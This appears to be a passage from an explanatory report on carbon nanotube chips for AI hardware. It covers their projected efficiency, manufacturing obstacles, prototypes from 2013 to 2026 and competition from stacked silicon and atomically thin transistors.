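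Later work at Stanford University lowered the estimate somewhat. Gilardi (2024), in *Design technology co-optimization of energy-efficient digital logic using carbon nanotubes*, found that earlier models could greatly underestimate a nanotube transistor's minimum leakage current. Gilardi ran over 350,000 simulations with improved models and projected a gain of up to seven times over silicon at the 2 nm node. Stanford's *Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors* attributes this gain to higher current, lower voltage and lower capacitance (the charge a circuit must move to switch).

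Other studies of whole processors projected much smaller gains. Bobba, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *System level benchmarking with yield-enhanced standard cell library*, calculated a 1.5-fold gain for a complete processor at the 16 nm node. Amarnath, Feng and colleagues, in *A Carbon Nanotube Transistor based RISC-V Processor using Pass Transistor Logic*, calculated a 2.9-fold gain for a processor with conventional circuits, although single logic gates had shown gains of up to tenfold. All of these studies are simulations, and their results are not directly comparable because they use different processors, nodes and assumed transistors.

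### Building transistors above finished circuits

Nanotubes also make it easier to build chips upwards. Making silicon transistors involves temperatures above 1,000 °C, which would damage or destroy any metal wires already on the wafer. Chipmakers therefore make the transistors first and put all the wiring on top.

Nanotubes grow at high temperatures, but manufacturers can grow them away from the wafer, mix them into a liquid and deposit them on the wafer later. MIT's process never heated the wafer above 325 °C, so the researchers could make two layers of wiring before adding the transistors, and then put more wiring on top of the transistors.

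The same method lets manufacturers make monolithic 3D chips by building several layers of circuits on top of one another on one wafer. Layers built in place can have finer and more numerous connections than the stacked chips of high-bandwidth memory. This could help with the memory wall by bringing memory closer to the arithmetic units. Gilardi projects that a layout with wiring above and below the transistors could improve the energy–delay product by up to another 1.9 times.

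Low temperatures may also make nanotubes cheaper to introduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could add nanotube layers to existing silicon production lines instead of building a new factory, which costs $15–20 billion for the most advanced chips.

### Metallic tubes and DREAM

A metallic tube lets current through even when its transistor should be off. This wastes power and can cause errors. Logic circuits represent 0 and 1 by low and high voltages, and the leaking current shifts these voltages towards each other. If they shift too far, the next circuit may read a 0 as a 1.

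MIT's microprocessor contains more than 10 million nanotubes. For a chip with exactly 10 million, the average number of metallic tubes would be:

| Share of semiconducting tubes | Metallic tubes on the chip |
|---|---|
| 66% (typical after growth) | 3.4 million |
| 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 100 |
| 99.999999% | 0.1 |

An average of 0.1 means that about one chip in ten would have a metallic tube.

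The MIT team calculated how pure the tubes would have to be for a circuit with one million logic gates (the small circuits that combine ones and zeros). A purity of 99.999% would be enough to limit the loss in energy–delay product to 5%. But the circuit would need 99.999999% purity to have a 99% chance that every pair of connected gates has an adequate safety margin against errors. The best tubes available at the time were about 99.99% pure, which means about 10,000 times as many metallic tubes as that limit allows.

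The team solved the problem with a design method called DREAM (designing resiliency against metallic CNTs). Some pairs of gates tolerate metallic tubes better than others. For example, a NAND gate (whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1) works more reliably when it feeds another NAND gate than when it feeds a NOR gate (whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 0). DREAM bans the vulnerable pairs, and design software builds the same functions from the others. In the simulations, this reduced the required purity from 99.999999% to 99.99%.

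To check the principle, the researchers made and measured 2,000 transistors, then calculated how a million pairs of gates built from them would behave. Over 99.99% of the NAND–NAND and NOR–NOR pairs kept 0 and 1 distinguishable, compared with about 97% of the pairs in which a NAND gate fed a NOR gate. DREAM can increase a circuit's energy use and delay by up to 10% each, and its area by up to 20%. The energy and delay increases together could raise the energy–delay product by up to 21%.

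If a chip contained 1,000 of these million-gate circuits, each with an independent 99% chance of meeting the requirement, the chance that all of them met it would be about 0.004%. A chip of that size would need purer tubes or stricter design rules.

Manufacturers can now sort nanotubes by mixing them with two polymers in water. The liquid separates into two layers, with semiconducting tubes in one and metallic tubes in the other. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, this routinely gives a semiconducting purity above 99.99%. They still think circuits must tolerate some metallic tubes, because making tubes pure enough for a chip with billions of transistors would be too expensive.

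Neural networks may be able to tolerate some of the errors caused by imperfect nanotubes. Hills (2018), in *Energy-efficient digital VLSI using carbon nanotube field-effect transistors*, analysed an image-recognition accelerator with the imperfect nanotubes of the time. With a technique for reducing arithmetic errors, the accelerator could keep 90% of the projected gain in energy–delay product for an accuracy target of 99%.

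### Bundles, alignment and density

Nanotubes attract one another and stick together in bundles. A bundle can stop a transistor from working, and loose clumps contaminate the wafer like dust. The MIT team removed them with a process called RINSE (removal of incubated nanotubes through selective exfoliation), which has three steps:

1. Soak the wafer in a liquid containing nanotubes, so that they settle on its surface.
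2. Coat the wafer with a polymer and heat it to about 200 °C.
3. Put the wafer in a solvent and shake it with ultrasound.

The coating leaves a very thin layer of carbon that holds single tubes in place while the bundles come loose. Without it, the ultrasound also strips away patches of good tubes. RINSE reduced the density of bundles more than 250-fold, and even seven hours of ultrasound did not remove the single tubes.

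The tubes must also be close together, because each one carries only about 10 microamps (millionths of an amp), according to the commentary *Carbon nanotubes* (2025). A transistor that carries 1 milliamp per micrometre of width therefore needs at least 100 tubes in each micrometre. The tubes should lie parallel in a single layer, since current loses energy wherever it passes from one tube to another.

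Manufacturers can grow aligned tubes directly, but this requires high temperatures and leaves too many metallic tubes, according to *A Strategy for Suppressing Bundling in Dielectrophoretically Assembled Carbon Nanotube Arrays* (2026). In most recent work, researchers instead sort the tubes in liquid, then line them up on the wafer. Liu, Han and colleagues did this across a wafer 10 cm wide, aligning the tubes to within 9 degrees (*Aligned, high-density semiconducting carbon nanotube arrays for high-performance electronics*, 2020).

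An alternative is to pull the tubes into place with an electric field. Earlier work with this method reached at most about 50 tubes per micrometre, partly because the field also makes the tubes repel one another. In *High-density monolayer carbon nanotube arrays assembled via synergistic shear flow and dielectrophoresis*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first lined up the tubes by sending the liquid carrying them through a narrow channel. This let them use a weaker field and pack more than twice as many tubes into a single layer.

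| Nanotubes | Tubes per micrometre |
|---|---|
| MIT microprocessor (2019) | 40–60 |
| Liu and colleagues (2020) | 100–200 |
| Chiu and colleagues (2025) | about 250 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | about 110 |
| Assumed in the 2018 projection | 500 |

### Getting current into the tubes

A perfect nanotube with perfect contacts would still have a resistance of about 6.45 kilohms, a limit set by quantum physics. Real contacts add more. Metal usually touches only the side of the tube, so the short contacts that small transistors need leave less surface for current to pass through.

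The lowest contact resistance that Chiu and colleagues cite is 6.5 kilohms per tube, for contacts 10 nm long. But contacts this good are hard to make for every tube on a chip. The 2018 study therefore also tried contact resistances that laboratories had already achieved with 9 nm contacts, which reduced the projected gain in energy–delay product from ninefold to at most sixfold.

The stretch of tube between the contact and the gate also resists the current. Chiu and colleagues covered this stretch with layers of silicon oxide and aluminium fluoride, each 1 nm thick. Negative charge where the two materials meet draws positive charge into the tube, which helps it conduct. The strongest version of this treatment cut the median resistance of the whole transistor by 85%.

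Even so, packing tubes densely does not guarantee a high current. One of the treated transistors had 250 tubes per micrometre but carried just over 0.4 milliamps per micrometre, or only about 1.6 microamps per tube.

### Matched n-type and p-type transistors

Modern logic circuits pair n-type transistors, which turn on when their gate voltage is high, with p-type transistors, which turn on when it is low. When the circuit is at rest, one of the two is always off, so almost no current flows. The two types must be well matched in current and switching voltage.

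Manufacturers make a silicon transistor n-type or p-type by firing atoms of other elements into the regions at each end of the channel. Doing the same to a nanotube would destroy its wall, which is only one atom thick. Untreated nanotubes also tend to become p-type in air, because oxygen and water stick to them. Many metals that work well as contacts for n-type tubes react with air.

MIT's process for making both p-type and n-type transistors is called MIXED (metal interface engineering crossed with electrostatic doping). It gives the p-type transistors platinum contacts and a silicon oxide coating. The n-type ones get titanium contacts and a hafnium oxide coating, in which the proportion of oxygen controls the switching voltage. All these materials are stable in air and compatible with silicon factories. The team tested more than 10,000 logic gates on one chip, and all of them worked.

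MIT's nanotubes were fairly sparse, and matching n-type and p-type transistors was harder in dense arrays. The p-type transistors in these arrays performed well before the n-type ones did, according to *Complementary Transistors Based on Aligned Semiconducting Carbon Nanotube Arrays*. Stanford University now reports n-type and p-type transistors with equal performance, made with a solid coating that chip factories could use.

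### Single transistors compared with silicon

The nanotube transistors that Liu and colleagues made in 2020 carried 1.3 milliamps of current per micrometre, more than commercial silicon transistors of similar size, according to *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices* (2025).

Engineers compare transistor sizes by the spacing between neighbouring gates, because a fair comparison has to cover the whole transistor, including its contacts. *Scaling aligned carbon nanotube transistors to a sub-10 nm node* (2023) describes a nanotube transistor with a gate spacing of 175 nm that carried 2.24 milliamps per micrometre. The paper reports that it was smaller than a silicon transistor of the 45 nm node and performed better. A memory cell built from six such transistors took up 0.976 square micrometres, about the same as a silicon cell of the much older 90 nm node, and used less power.

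The same team made a smaller transistor with a spacing of 61 nm and compared it with p-type silicon transistors of the 10 nm node. They concluded that nanotubes could outperform silicon at this node. Matching its size would require a spacing below 55 nm, which is still only a projection.

A transistor's speed and efficiency depend on voltage and capacitance as well as current. In tests of the 175 nm device, the researchers varied the gate voltage between −2.2 and 3 volts, far beyond the 0.375-volt supply in the 2018 projection. Chiu and colleagues also point out that in most record-setting nanotube transistors, the gate overlaps the contacts. This overlap adds capacitance, so the transistor takes longer to switch and uses more energy.

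Very high frequencies can be misleading for a similar reason. *Terahertz metal–oxide–semiconductor transistors based on aligned carbon nanotube arrays* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports transistors that work at terahertz frequencies (a terahertz is 1,000 gigahertz). Such figures usually give the highest frequency at which a single transistor can amplify a signal. A processor's clock is much slower because signals must pass through many transistors and wires in each cycle. The nanotube test circuits that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite reached just over 5 gigahertz.

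Leakage has also fallen. Beihang University's *Beihang-PKU joint team unveils a new post-treatment strategy for carbon-based devices* (2026) describes using gamma rays to reduce the effects of organic molecules left near the tubes. This cut leakage to 112 picoamps (trillionths of an amp) per micrometre, close to the target of 100 for low-power chips.

Nanotube transistors must also remain stable for years. Without a protective coating, the voltage at which they switch can shift by 0.2 to 0.5 volts depending on how they were last used, which is about as large as the entire supply voltage in the 2018 projection. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that an aluminium oxide coating reduces the shift to less than 0.05 volts. The switching voltage also drifts slowly during long use, especially when the chip is hot. Nanotube manufacturers lack the well-tested models that silicon manufacturers have for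 predicting this drift.

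## What have carbon nanotube chips been shown to do?

Since 2013, researchers have built several working chips from nanotube transistors. These chips have run simple programs, identified gases and recognised handwritten digits. All are prototypes, and the largest speed and efficiency gains reported for them come from simulations or projections.

### The first nanotube computer (2013)

A group at Stanford University built the first computer that used only nanotube transistors, with 178 in total. Stanford said the number was so low because the group used the university's own chip-making facilities instead of a factory. All the transistors were p-type, so the circuits lacked the matched pairs of p-type and n-type transistors used in modern logic. The main memory was outside the chip.

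The computer had a single instruction, SUBNEG, which subtracts one number from another and, if the result is negative, jumps to a different point in the program. According to Physics World, a machine that repeats this step can in principle do any calculation if it has enough memory. The computer worked on one bit (a 0 or 1) at a time, while modern computers handle 32 or 64 bits together. Its clock ran at 1 kHz, or a thousand cycles per second, according to Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017).

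The group ran a basic operating system on the computer, which switched between counting and sorting numbers. The computer also reproduced 20 instructions from MIPS, a commercial instruction set. The tests ran on a physical chip, but a 1 kHz computer could not test the projected tenfold gain over silicon.

### Sensors, memory and logic in one stack (2017)

Members of the same group, some of them now at MIT, next built a monolithic 3D chip that identified gases. *Three-dimensional integration of nanotechnologies for computing and data storage* (2017) gives its size as more than two million nanotube transistors and more than one million memory cells. The chip had four layers, from top to bottom:

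- about a million nanotube transistors that acted as gas sensors
- a memory array of one megabit
- another million or so nanotube transistors, which processed the readings
- ordinary silicon circuits, which connected the chip to outside equipment

The memory was resistive RAM (RRAM), which stores each bit as a high or low electrical resistance and keeps it when the power is off. Each sensor sat directly above a memory cell. The chip could therefore read all its sensors in parallel and write the results straight into memory, as MIT News reported. In an ordinary design, the readings would have to pass through far fewer wires between separate chips.

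The researchers attached DNA and other molecules to the nanotubes in the sensors. A gas changed the resistance of some sensors more than others, and a machine-learning algorithm in the third layer identified the gas from the pattern of changes. The team tested the chip on nitrogen and on vapours from lemon juice, white vinegar, rubbing alcohol and beer.

The process was crude by industrial standards. The laboratory's equipment could not make transistors smaller than a micrometre, and each transistor had only about ten nanotubes per micrometre of width. But the team could add each nanotube layer at 200 °C, cool enough not to damage the layers below. The vertical connections were about a thousand times as dense as those between conventional stacked chips. Franz Kreupl, a physicist who was not involved in the work, told Physics Today that getting millions of nanotubes to form working elements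 was "amazing".

This chip had two million transistors and later ones had thousands, but these totals are a poor guide to how advanced the chips were. About half of this chip's transistors were sensors, and it did one fixed job, while a processor has to follow whatever program it receives. According to Hills and colleagues, nobody had yet built a complete digital system from matched n-type and p-type nanotube transistors when they began their 2019 processor.

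### A processor that runs standard programs (2019)

That processor, MIT's RV16X-NANO, has 14,702 nanotube transistors of both types. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that commercial chips also use. The designers started from a 32-bit RISC-V processor, shortened its numbers to 16 bits and cut its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers in use) from 16 to 4. They made the chips on silicon wafers 15 cm across at roughly a 1-micrometre node, similar to silicon chips of the 1980s.

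The first program printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs." The team then tested all 31 instructions in the set, and the processor carried them out correctly. Unlike the 2013 computer, it can run programs that standard software tools have translated into RISC-V instructions.

The team ran the chip at 10 kHz because the equipment that recorded its 120 signals could not go faster. A simulation in design software put the maximum at 1.19 MHz, about 119 times as fast, using a model based on measurements of the team's nanotube transistors. For comparison, Intel's first 16-bit processor, the 8086 of 1978, had about 29,000 transistors and ran at 5 MHz.

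At 10 kHz, the chip used 969 microwatts, mostly through leakage, or about 97 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per clock cycle. An H100 could do about 136,000 operations with that energy at its rated efficiency of 1.4 TOPS/W. The slow clock makes the nanotube chip look worse in this comparison, because leakage continues at the same rate at any clock speed. At 1.19 MHz, the same leakage would come to less than 1 nanojoule per cycle, though switching the transistors more often would use extra energy. The chip was far from a test of the projected tenfold gain, which depends on much smaller transistors and a supply voltage of about 0.4 volts instead of 1.8.

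The processor was also a poor match for AI. Its instruction set has no multiplication, so programs must multiply using additions and shifts. RV16X-NANO was mainly valuable as a test of manufacturing. It showed that thousands of nanotube transistors made with the silicon industry's design software and materials could work together, once the team had dealt with bundles and metallic tubes.

### A small tensor processor (2024)

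Researchers at Peking University built a nanotube chip specifically for neural networks (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit*). It has 3,000 transistors and a 3-by-3 systolic array, which makes nine cells. Google's first TPU had about 7,300 times as many. The nanotube cells work with 2-bit whole numbers, which can take only four values.

A five-layer neural network based on the chip recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy, at a power of 295 microwatts. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images that researchers have used since the 1990s. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and the network only has to choose between ten answers.

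MNIST is a very easy test by current standards. In 1998, neural networks on ordinary computers got about 99% of the digits right, and a much simpler method with a single layer of weights got about 88%. The nanotube result is therefore evidence that the circuits can do the arithmetic of a neural network, but we can't infer much from it about how well such a chip would handle a difficult task.

Current AI workloads are also much larger. LeNet-5, one of the 1998 networks, needs about 340,000 multiply–accumulates per image, or roughly 0.7 million operations. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 200,000 times as many for each token. Some weight matrices in a model that size have 8,192 rows and columns, so a three-by-three grid would have to process each of them in about 7.5 million pieces.

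Si and colleagues also simulated a more powerful version of the chip, which they did not build. It would work with 8-bit numbers and use nanotube transistors at the 180 nm node. The two sets of results need to be kept apart:

| | Chip that the team built | Version that the team simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 2-bit whole numbers | 8-bit numbers |
| Result | up to 88% on MNIST | clock speed of 850 MHz |
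| Power or efficiency | 295 microwatts | 1 TOPS/W |

News reports sometimes combined the power and efficiency figures. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* gave the 295 microwatts and the trillion operations per watt in one sentence, as if both described the same chip.

The simulated efficiency is not high for an AI chip in 2026. Nvidia's figures imply about 7 TOPS/W at the same precision for a data centre full of Rubin GPUs. But Rubin uses a far newer process than the simulated chip's 180 nm node, which silicon chips reached around 1999. The result would be promising for nanotubes if a silicon chip of the same design were clearly less efficient at 180 nm, and if the advantage lasted at smaller sizes.

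Speed would also depend on the size of the grid. A nine-cell grid running at 850 MHz could do at most 15.3 billion operations per second. Rubin's rated speed with 8-bit numbers is more than a million times as high.

Zhang Zhiyong, one of the researchers, said that nanotube transistors were faster than commercial silicon ones and used less power. Peking University's *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips* (2024) put the advantage at tenfold. That claim is about individual transistors, and the digit test did not compare the chip with a silicon one.

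### A 3D chip from a commercial factory (2025)

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a monolithic 3D chip that combines silicon circuits, RRAM and nanotube transistors. It was made by SkyWater Technology, an American company that manufactures chips for other firms. SkyWater built the upper layers at no more than 415 °C on 20 cm wafers, using its 90/130 nm process. The silicon industry introduced those process generations in the early 2000s.

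The researchers compared the chip with a flat one of the same area and delay that had silicon circuits and RRAM but no nanotubes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), the 3D design could read four times as much data from its memory and do four times as much computing in the same time.

This gain came from placing nanotube transistors above the silicon, not from faster switching. Each RRAM cell needs a transistor that connects it to the rest of the circuit when the chip reads or writes it. In a flat chip, these transistors take up space in the silicon. A nanotube transistor can do the same job in a higher layer, which frees the silicon for other circuits. The designers put the sense amplifiers, which detect the weak signals from the memory cells, inside the memory arrays instead of beside them. More amplifiers fit into the same area, so the chip can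 read more cells at once.

Earlier work at the same factory supports this explanation. *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Yu, 2024) describes how MIT's process moved from the university to SkyWater. Yu compared memory cells that used nanotube transistors with cells that used silicon ones, made on the same wafers. They took up the same area and were about equal in read power, write energy, write time and how long they lasted. For this purpose, a nanotube transistor that can go on an upper layer only has to be about as good as an old silicon one, which is much easier to achieve than beating the best silicon.

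Reports about the chip contain several larger numbers, which rest on weaker evidence. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* gives three levels of improvement:

| Improvement over flat chips | What it applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| about 4 times | the prototype | measured |
| up to 12 times | taller designs with more layers, running AI workloads such as ones from Meta's Llama model | simulated |
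| 100 to 1,000 times, in energy–delay product | future designs | projected |

According to the announcement, the chip also outperforms flat chips by about an order of magnitude "in hardware tests and simulations", but only the simulated designs reach that level.

A thousandfold gain in energy–delay product would take, for example, a chip that was 32 times as fast and used a thirty-second of the energy per operation. The year before, Yu had projected a gain of more than five times for 3D designs with the same area and memory capacity as a flat chip. The two figures are compatible because they cover different designs, but they show how much the projected gain depends on what researchers assume about future chips.

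A flat chip from SkyWater's 90/130 nm process is a sensible baseline for measuring what stacking adds, because nearly everything else stays the same. But four times the bandwidth of an old kind of chip can still be far below the 19.2 TB per second of a Rubin GPU. To compete with Rubin, manufacturers would probably have to build nanotube and memory layers on top of much newer silicon.

The project's clearest achievement is in manufacturing. University laboratories had built 3D chips before, but Stanford University describes this chip as the first to show clear performance gains and come from a commercial factory. The team has also produced a process design kit, the files and rules engineers need to design chips for a particular factory. Other groups could use it to design their own 3D chips with nanotubes.

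### Stacked nanotube logic (2026)

In July 2026, a team led by Xuelei Liang at Peking University reported the first logic circuits in which one nanotube transistor sits on top of another of the opposite type. This design, called a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), stacks the two halves of a single logic gate, so the two transistors take up no more area than one. Earlier 3D chips had stacked whole layers of logic, memory and sensors. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) describes the results.

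Unequal currents in the n-type and p-type transistors had held the design back, as had the risk of damaging the lower transistor while making the upper one. Liang's team put the n-type transistor on top and changed the structure so that the two currents matched closely without chemical doping.

The simplest circuit was an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1.0 volts. At 1.0 volts, a small change in the input voltage changed the output voltage by up to 164 times as much. A gain this high helps keep 0 and 1 distinct as signals pass from one gate to the next.

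The team also made NOR, OR, NAND and AND gates, a four-transistor memory cell, and a five-stage ring oscillator. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. With two transistors per inverter, a five-stage ring needs only ten. Each trip around the loop flips the signal between 0 and 1, so it never settles. Engineers use the switching speed to measure how fast the transistors work.

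In another test, the researchers connected an inverter to a light detector made from two stacked layers of nanotubes. The circuit responded to infrared light with wavelengths from 1,200 to 1,900 nm. It could be useful in sensors that process their own signals, but it is far from being an AI accelerator.

Flat nanotube circuits are more developed. Beihang University's *Beihang-PKU joint team achieves breakthrough in key technology* (2025) reports a ring oscillator with 501 stages and 1,004 transistors that kept working after a very high radiation dose of 6 megarads. Ordinary silicon chips need special protection in such conditions, so nanotube chips might be useful in spacecraft and nuclear plants even if they were slower than the best silicon chips.

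Silicon manufacturers are also working on stacked transistors, in far larger circuits. In June 2026, IBM presented a silicon chip made with a process that stacks transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the chip is about the size of a fingernail and holds almost 100 billion transistors. IBM thinks it could reach the market within five years. TrendForce cites an industry roadmap that places commercial CFETs around 2032.

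### How the numbers compare with a current accelerator

Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. The table shows how many times more transistors it has than each nanotube chip or circuit.

| Chip or circuit | Nanotube transistors | Rubin has this many times more |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford computer (2013) | 178 | 1.9 billion |
| Gas-sensing stack (2017) | over 2 million | up to 170,000 |
| RV16X-NANO (2019) | 14,702 | 23 million |
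| Peking University tensor processor (2024) | 3,000 | 110 million |
| Beihang ring oscillator, flat (2025) | 1,004 | 330 million |
| Peking University ring oscillator, stacked (2026) | about 10 | 34 billion |

The transistor counts do not rise over time, partly because the researchers were testing different things. The 2026 team wanted only to show that a new way of stacking transistors worked, and ten were enough for that. The table omits the 2025 chip from SkyWater because it also relies on silicon, so counting only its nanotube transistors would be a poor way to describe it.

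Density is as big a problem as the total number of transistors. The core of RV16X-NANO is a square about 6.9 mm wide, with roughly 300 transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 100 million in an H100. At RV16X-NANO's density, a chip with as many transistors as Rubin would cover about 1,100 square metres, the area of about four tennis courts. Laboratories have made smaller nanotube transistors, but nobody has yet reported a complete processor with billions of them.

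### Products and frontier AI models

When MIT announced RV16X-NANO in August 2019, Max Shulaker, who led the work, said that chips made entirely from nanotubes could be on sale in "fewer than five years" and that it was "no longer a question of if, but when". MIT News' *MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes*, which reported his comments, added that nobody could give a date.

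In July 2024, a month before the five-year period ended, Peking University's new carbon nanotube chip had 3,000 transistors and was still a research prototype. As of December 2026, no company appears to sell a carbon nanotube processor.

Part of the 2019 plan succeeded. The MIT team had begun moving its methods into a silicon factory with support from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and SkyWater can now make nanotube transistors on its production wafers. But the forecast was about chips made entirely from nanotubes, while SkyWater's chip combines them with silicon and is a prototype.

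The first commercial uses may be in sensors or radio equipment rather than processors. In 2017, Shulaker was working with the chip company Analog Devices to turn the gas-sensing chip into a product. Radio amplifiers are another candidate because they need far fewer transistors than processors. A 2026 review, *Research Progress in Radio-Frequency Electronics Based on Aligned Carbon Nanotube Arrays*, finds that nanotube amplifiers for very high radio frequencies are starting to match commercial ones in overall performance. It still lists uneven tube diameters, contact resistance and packaging as obstacles to industrial production.

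There is also no sign that anyone has trained or run a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time) on nanotube chips. Developers use silicon accelerators for both. None of the nanotube processors built so far could do either in a reasonable time. If RV16X-NANO could do one operation per cycle at its tested speed of 10 kHz, it would take more than five months to produce one token from a model with 70 billion weights. Training a model that requires 10^26 training operations would take over 300 trillion years. The real times would be longer, because the processor needs many instructions for each multiplication.

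The 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 GB, so memory would be a problem even before speed. The processor's 16-bit addresses can distinguish only 65,536 locations. The 2017 stack had about a million memory cells, or roughly 0.13 MB if each holds one bit, so storing the model would take more than half a million such chips.

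## Which other new kinds of chip are being developed?

Several other technologies compete with carbon nanotubes for use in future AI hardware. Some keep the digital design of today's accelerators but improve the transistor, by stacking silicon transistors or by replacing the silicon with a material a few atoms thick. Others change how a chip multiplies and adds, using currents in memory cells, pulses like those of nerve cells, or light.

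### Stacked silicon

On today's chips, the n-type and p-type transistors of a logic circuit lie side by side. Silicon manufacturers plan to stack one on the other in a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), as Peking University's team has done with nanotubes.

Designers build logic from small standard blocks called cells, so comparing cell areas shows how much space stacking transistors could save. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) describes the latest plan from imec, a chip research centre in Belgium. At the 2 nm node, gates are 48 nm apart and a cell is about 132 nm high, as seen from above. At the 0.3 nm node, which would use stacked transistors, gates would be 39 nm apart and cells about 50 nm high. A cell with the same number of gates would take up less than a third of the area. Most of the saving would come from the height, which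 would shrink by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.2 for the gate spacing.

Manufacturers can build CFETs in two ways. In the monolithic method, they make both transistors in a single series of steps, which requires carving and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the sequential method, they pattern the upper and lower transistors separately. Each step is simpler, but they have to turn the wafer over twice, which distorts it and makes the connections hard to line up. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, the monolithic method is likely to reach factories first unless alignment improves.

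The lower transistors are hard to reach with wires, so imec connects them from the back of the wafer. In 2026, it reported an improved version of this step that gave the lower p-type transistors five times as much current. The share of them that survived manufacture rose from 45% to 85%, but a chip with billions of transistors needs a share very close to 100%.

The best-known demonstration is the 0.7 nm technology that IBM (2026) announced in June. IBM bonds two wafers together and staggers the upper transistors relative to the lower ones. Each layer can have its own channel material. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its 2 nm technology, but a chip designer cannot get both gains in full. An efficiency gain of 70% means 1.7 times as many operations per joule, or about 41% less energy per operation.

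Lee wrote that the chip had "demonstrated" the efficiency gain, but IBM calls the gain a projection. The tests IBM describes covered the bonding, the use of different channel materials, and inverters, which switched as expected. The figure of almost 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail describes the technology's density, which is nearly twice that of IBM's 2 nm chip. IBM did not announce a working processor of that size.

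IBM's researchers also estimate that an accelerator made this way could do 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as popular accelerators today (IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*). Twice as many transistors running 50% faster would give only a threefold gain. Nvidia already rates Rubin at 17,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

The memory result may matter more for AI. IBM reports "40 percent scaling" for SRAM, which means more of this fast on-chip memory fits in the same space. SRAM has shrunk very little in recent generations, and accelerators often wait for data from memory outside the chip.

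Other manufacturers are working on the same idea. Wang (2026), in *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*, reports that Samsung has made stacked transistors with gates 42 nm apart, closer together than in today's 2 nm chips.

Heat is one of the main obstacles, since stacking puts more transistors into the same area. IBM told Lee that it was still working on thermal noise and on fitting the technology into existing computer systems. IBM aims to start production within five years. On imec's roadmap, the first stacked transistors arrive in the early 2030s according to alwaysbecurious, and in 2034 according to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, which explains that the years mark the end of development, not the start of production. For the 0.3 nm node, Mujtaba gives 2040 and Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by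 2038*, gives 2038.

IBM's previous transistor design took about ten years to reach factories. IBM Research presented the nanosheet, a transistor whose gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon, in 2015. IBM (2021) announced a 2 nm chip based on it, and the 2 nm node entered mass production around 2025.

### Why steady progress in silicon makes it harder for rivals

Silicon chips keep improving while a new technology is being developed, so it has to beat the ones on sale when it is ready. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many other companies, plans to start production with its next major generation of manufacturing process, A14, in 2028. *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Chang, Chung and Huang, 2026) reports that A14 should be 10–15% faster than the 2 nm process at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. It should also fit almost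 20% more logic into the same area.

If silicon made a second improvement of that size by 2031, a silicon chip would need only 49–56% of the power that a 2 nm chip needs for the same work. A rival technology that halved the power of a 2 nm chip would then have lost almost all of its advantage, unless it had improved too.

Manufacturers are also improving the package around the chip. TSMC (2026) plans a package for 2028 that can hold about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with eight stacks for Rubin. This would supply the processors with much more data without requiring a new kind of transistor.

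Silicon is not improving very fast. TSMC's A13 process, due in 2029, reduces chip area by only 6% compared with A14. At this rate, a new kind of chip that was ten times as efficient as silicon would stay ahead for many years. But most of the alternatives have shown gains that large only in simulations, or only for one part of a computer.

Silicon manufacturers can also adopt a rival's ideas. In imec's roadmap, the first stacked transistors still use silicon. An atomically thin material then replaces it in the channel around 2041, according to alwaysbecurious, or 2043, according to Mujtaba.

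### Atomically thin materials

Engineers are also developing transistors with channels made of two-dimensional (2D) materials. One example is molybdenum disulphide, which forms sheets three atoms thick, with a layer of metal atoms between two layers of sulphur. Like nanotubes, these sheets are thin enough for the gate to turn the current off even when the channel is very short. They also avoid the problem of metallic tubes, because the usual form of molybdenum disulphide is always semiconducting.

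In June 2026, imec, TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML presented 2D transistors made on 300 mm silicon wafers, the size that advanced chip factories use. The n-type transistors used molybdenum disulphide, and the p-type ones used tungsten disulphide or tungsten diselenide. Both types were on the same wafer, with gates 50 nm apart and channels as short as 28 nm (Semiconductor Today, 2026).

The team reversed the usual order of manufacture, as a diagram from the VLSI Symposium (2026) shows. They first made the metal contacts by filling trenches with tungsten, then laid the thin sheet over them. After that, they added an insulating layer and the gate on top. This meant they did not have to build metal contacts on top of a fragile sheet. (The caption to the diagram gives the n-type and p-type materials the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

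Ninety-four percent of the transistors worked, meaning they carried more than 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. Both types turned off at a gate voltage of zero, which makes them easier to use in circuits. The p-type transistors with tungsten diselenide performed nearly as well as the best laboratory devices.

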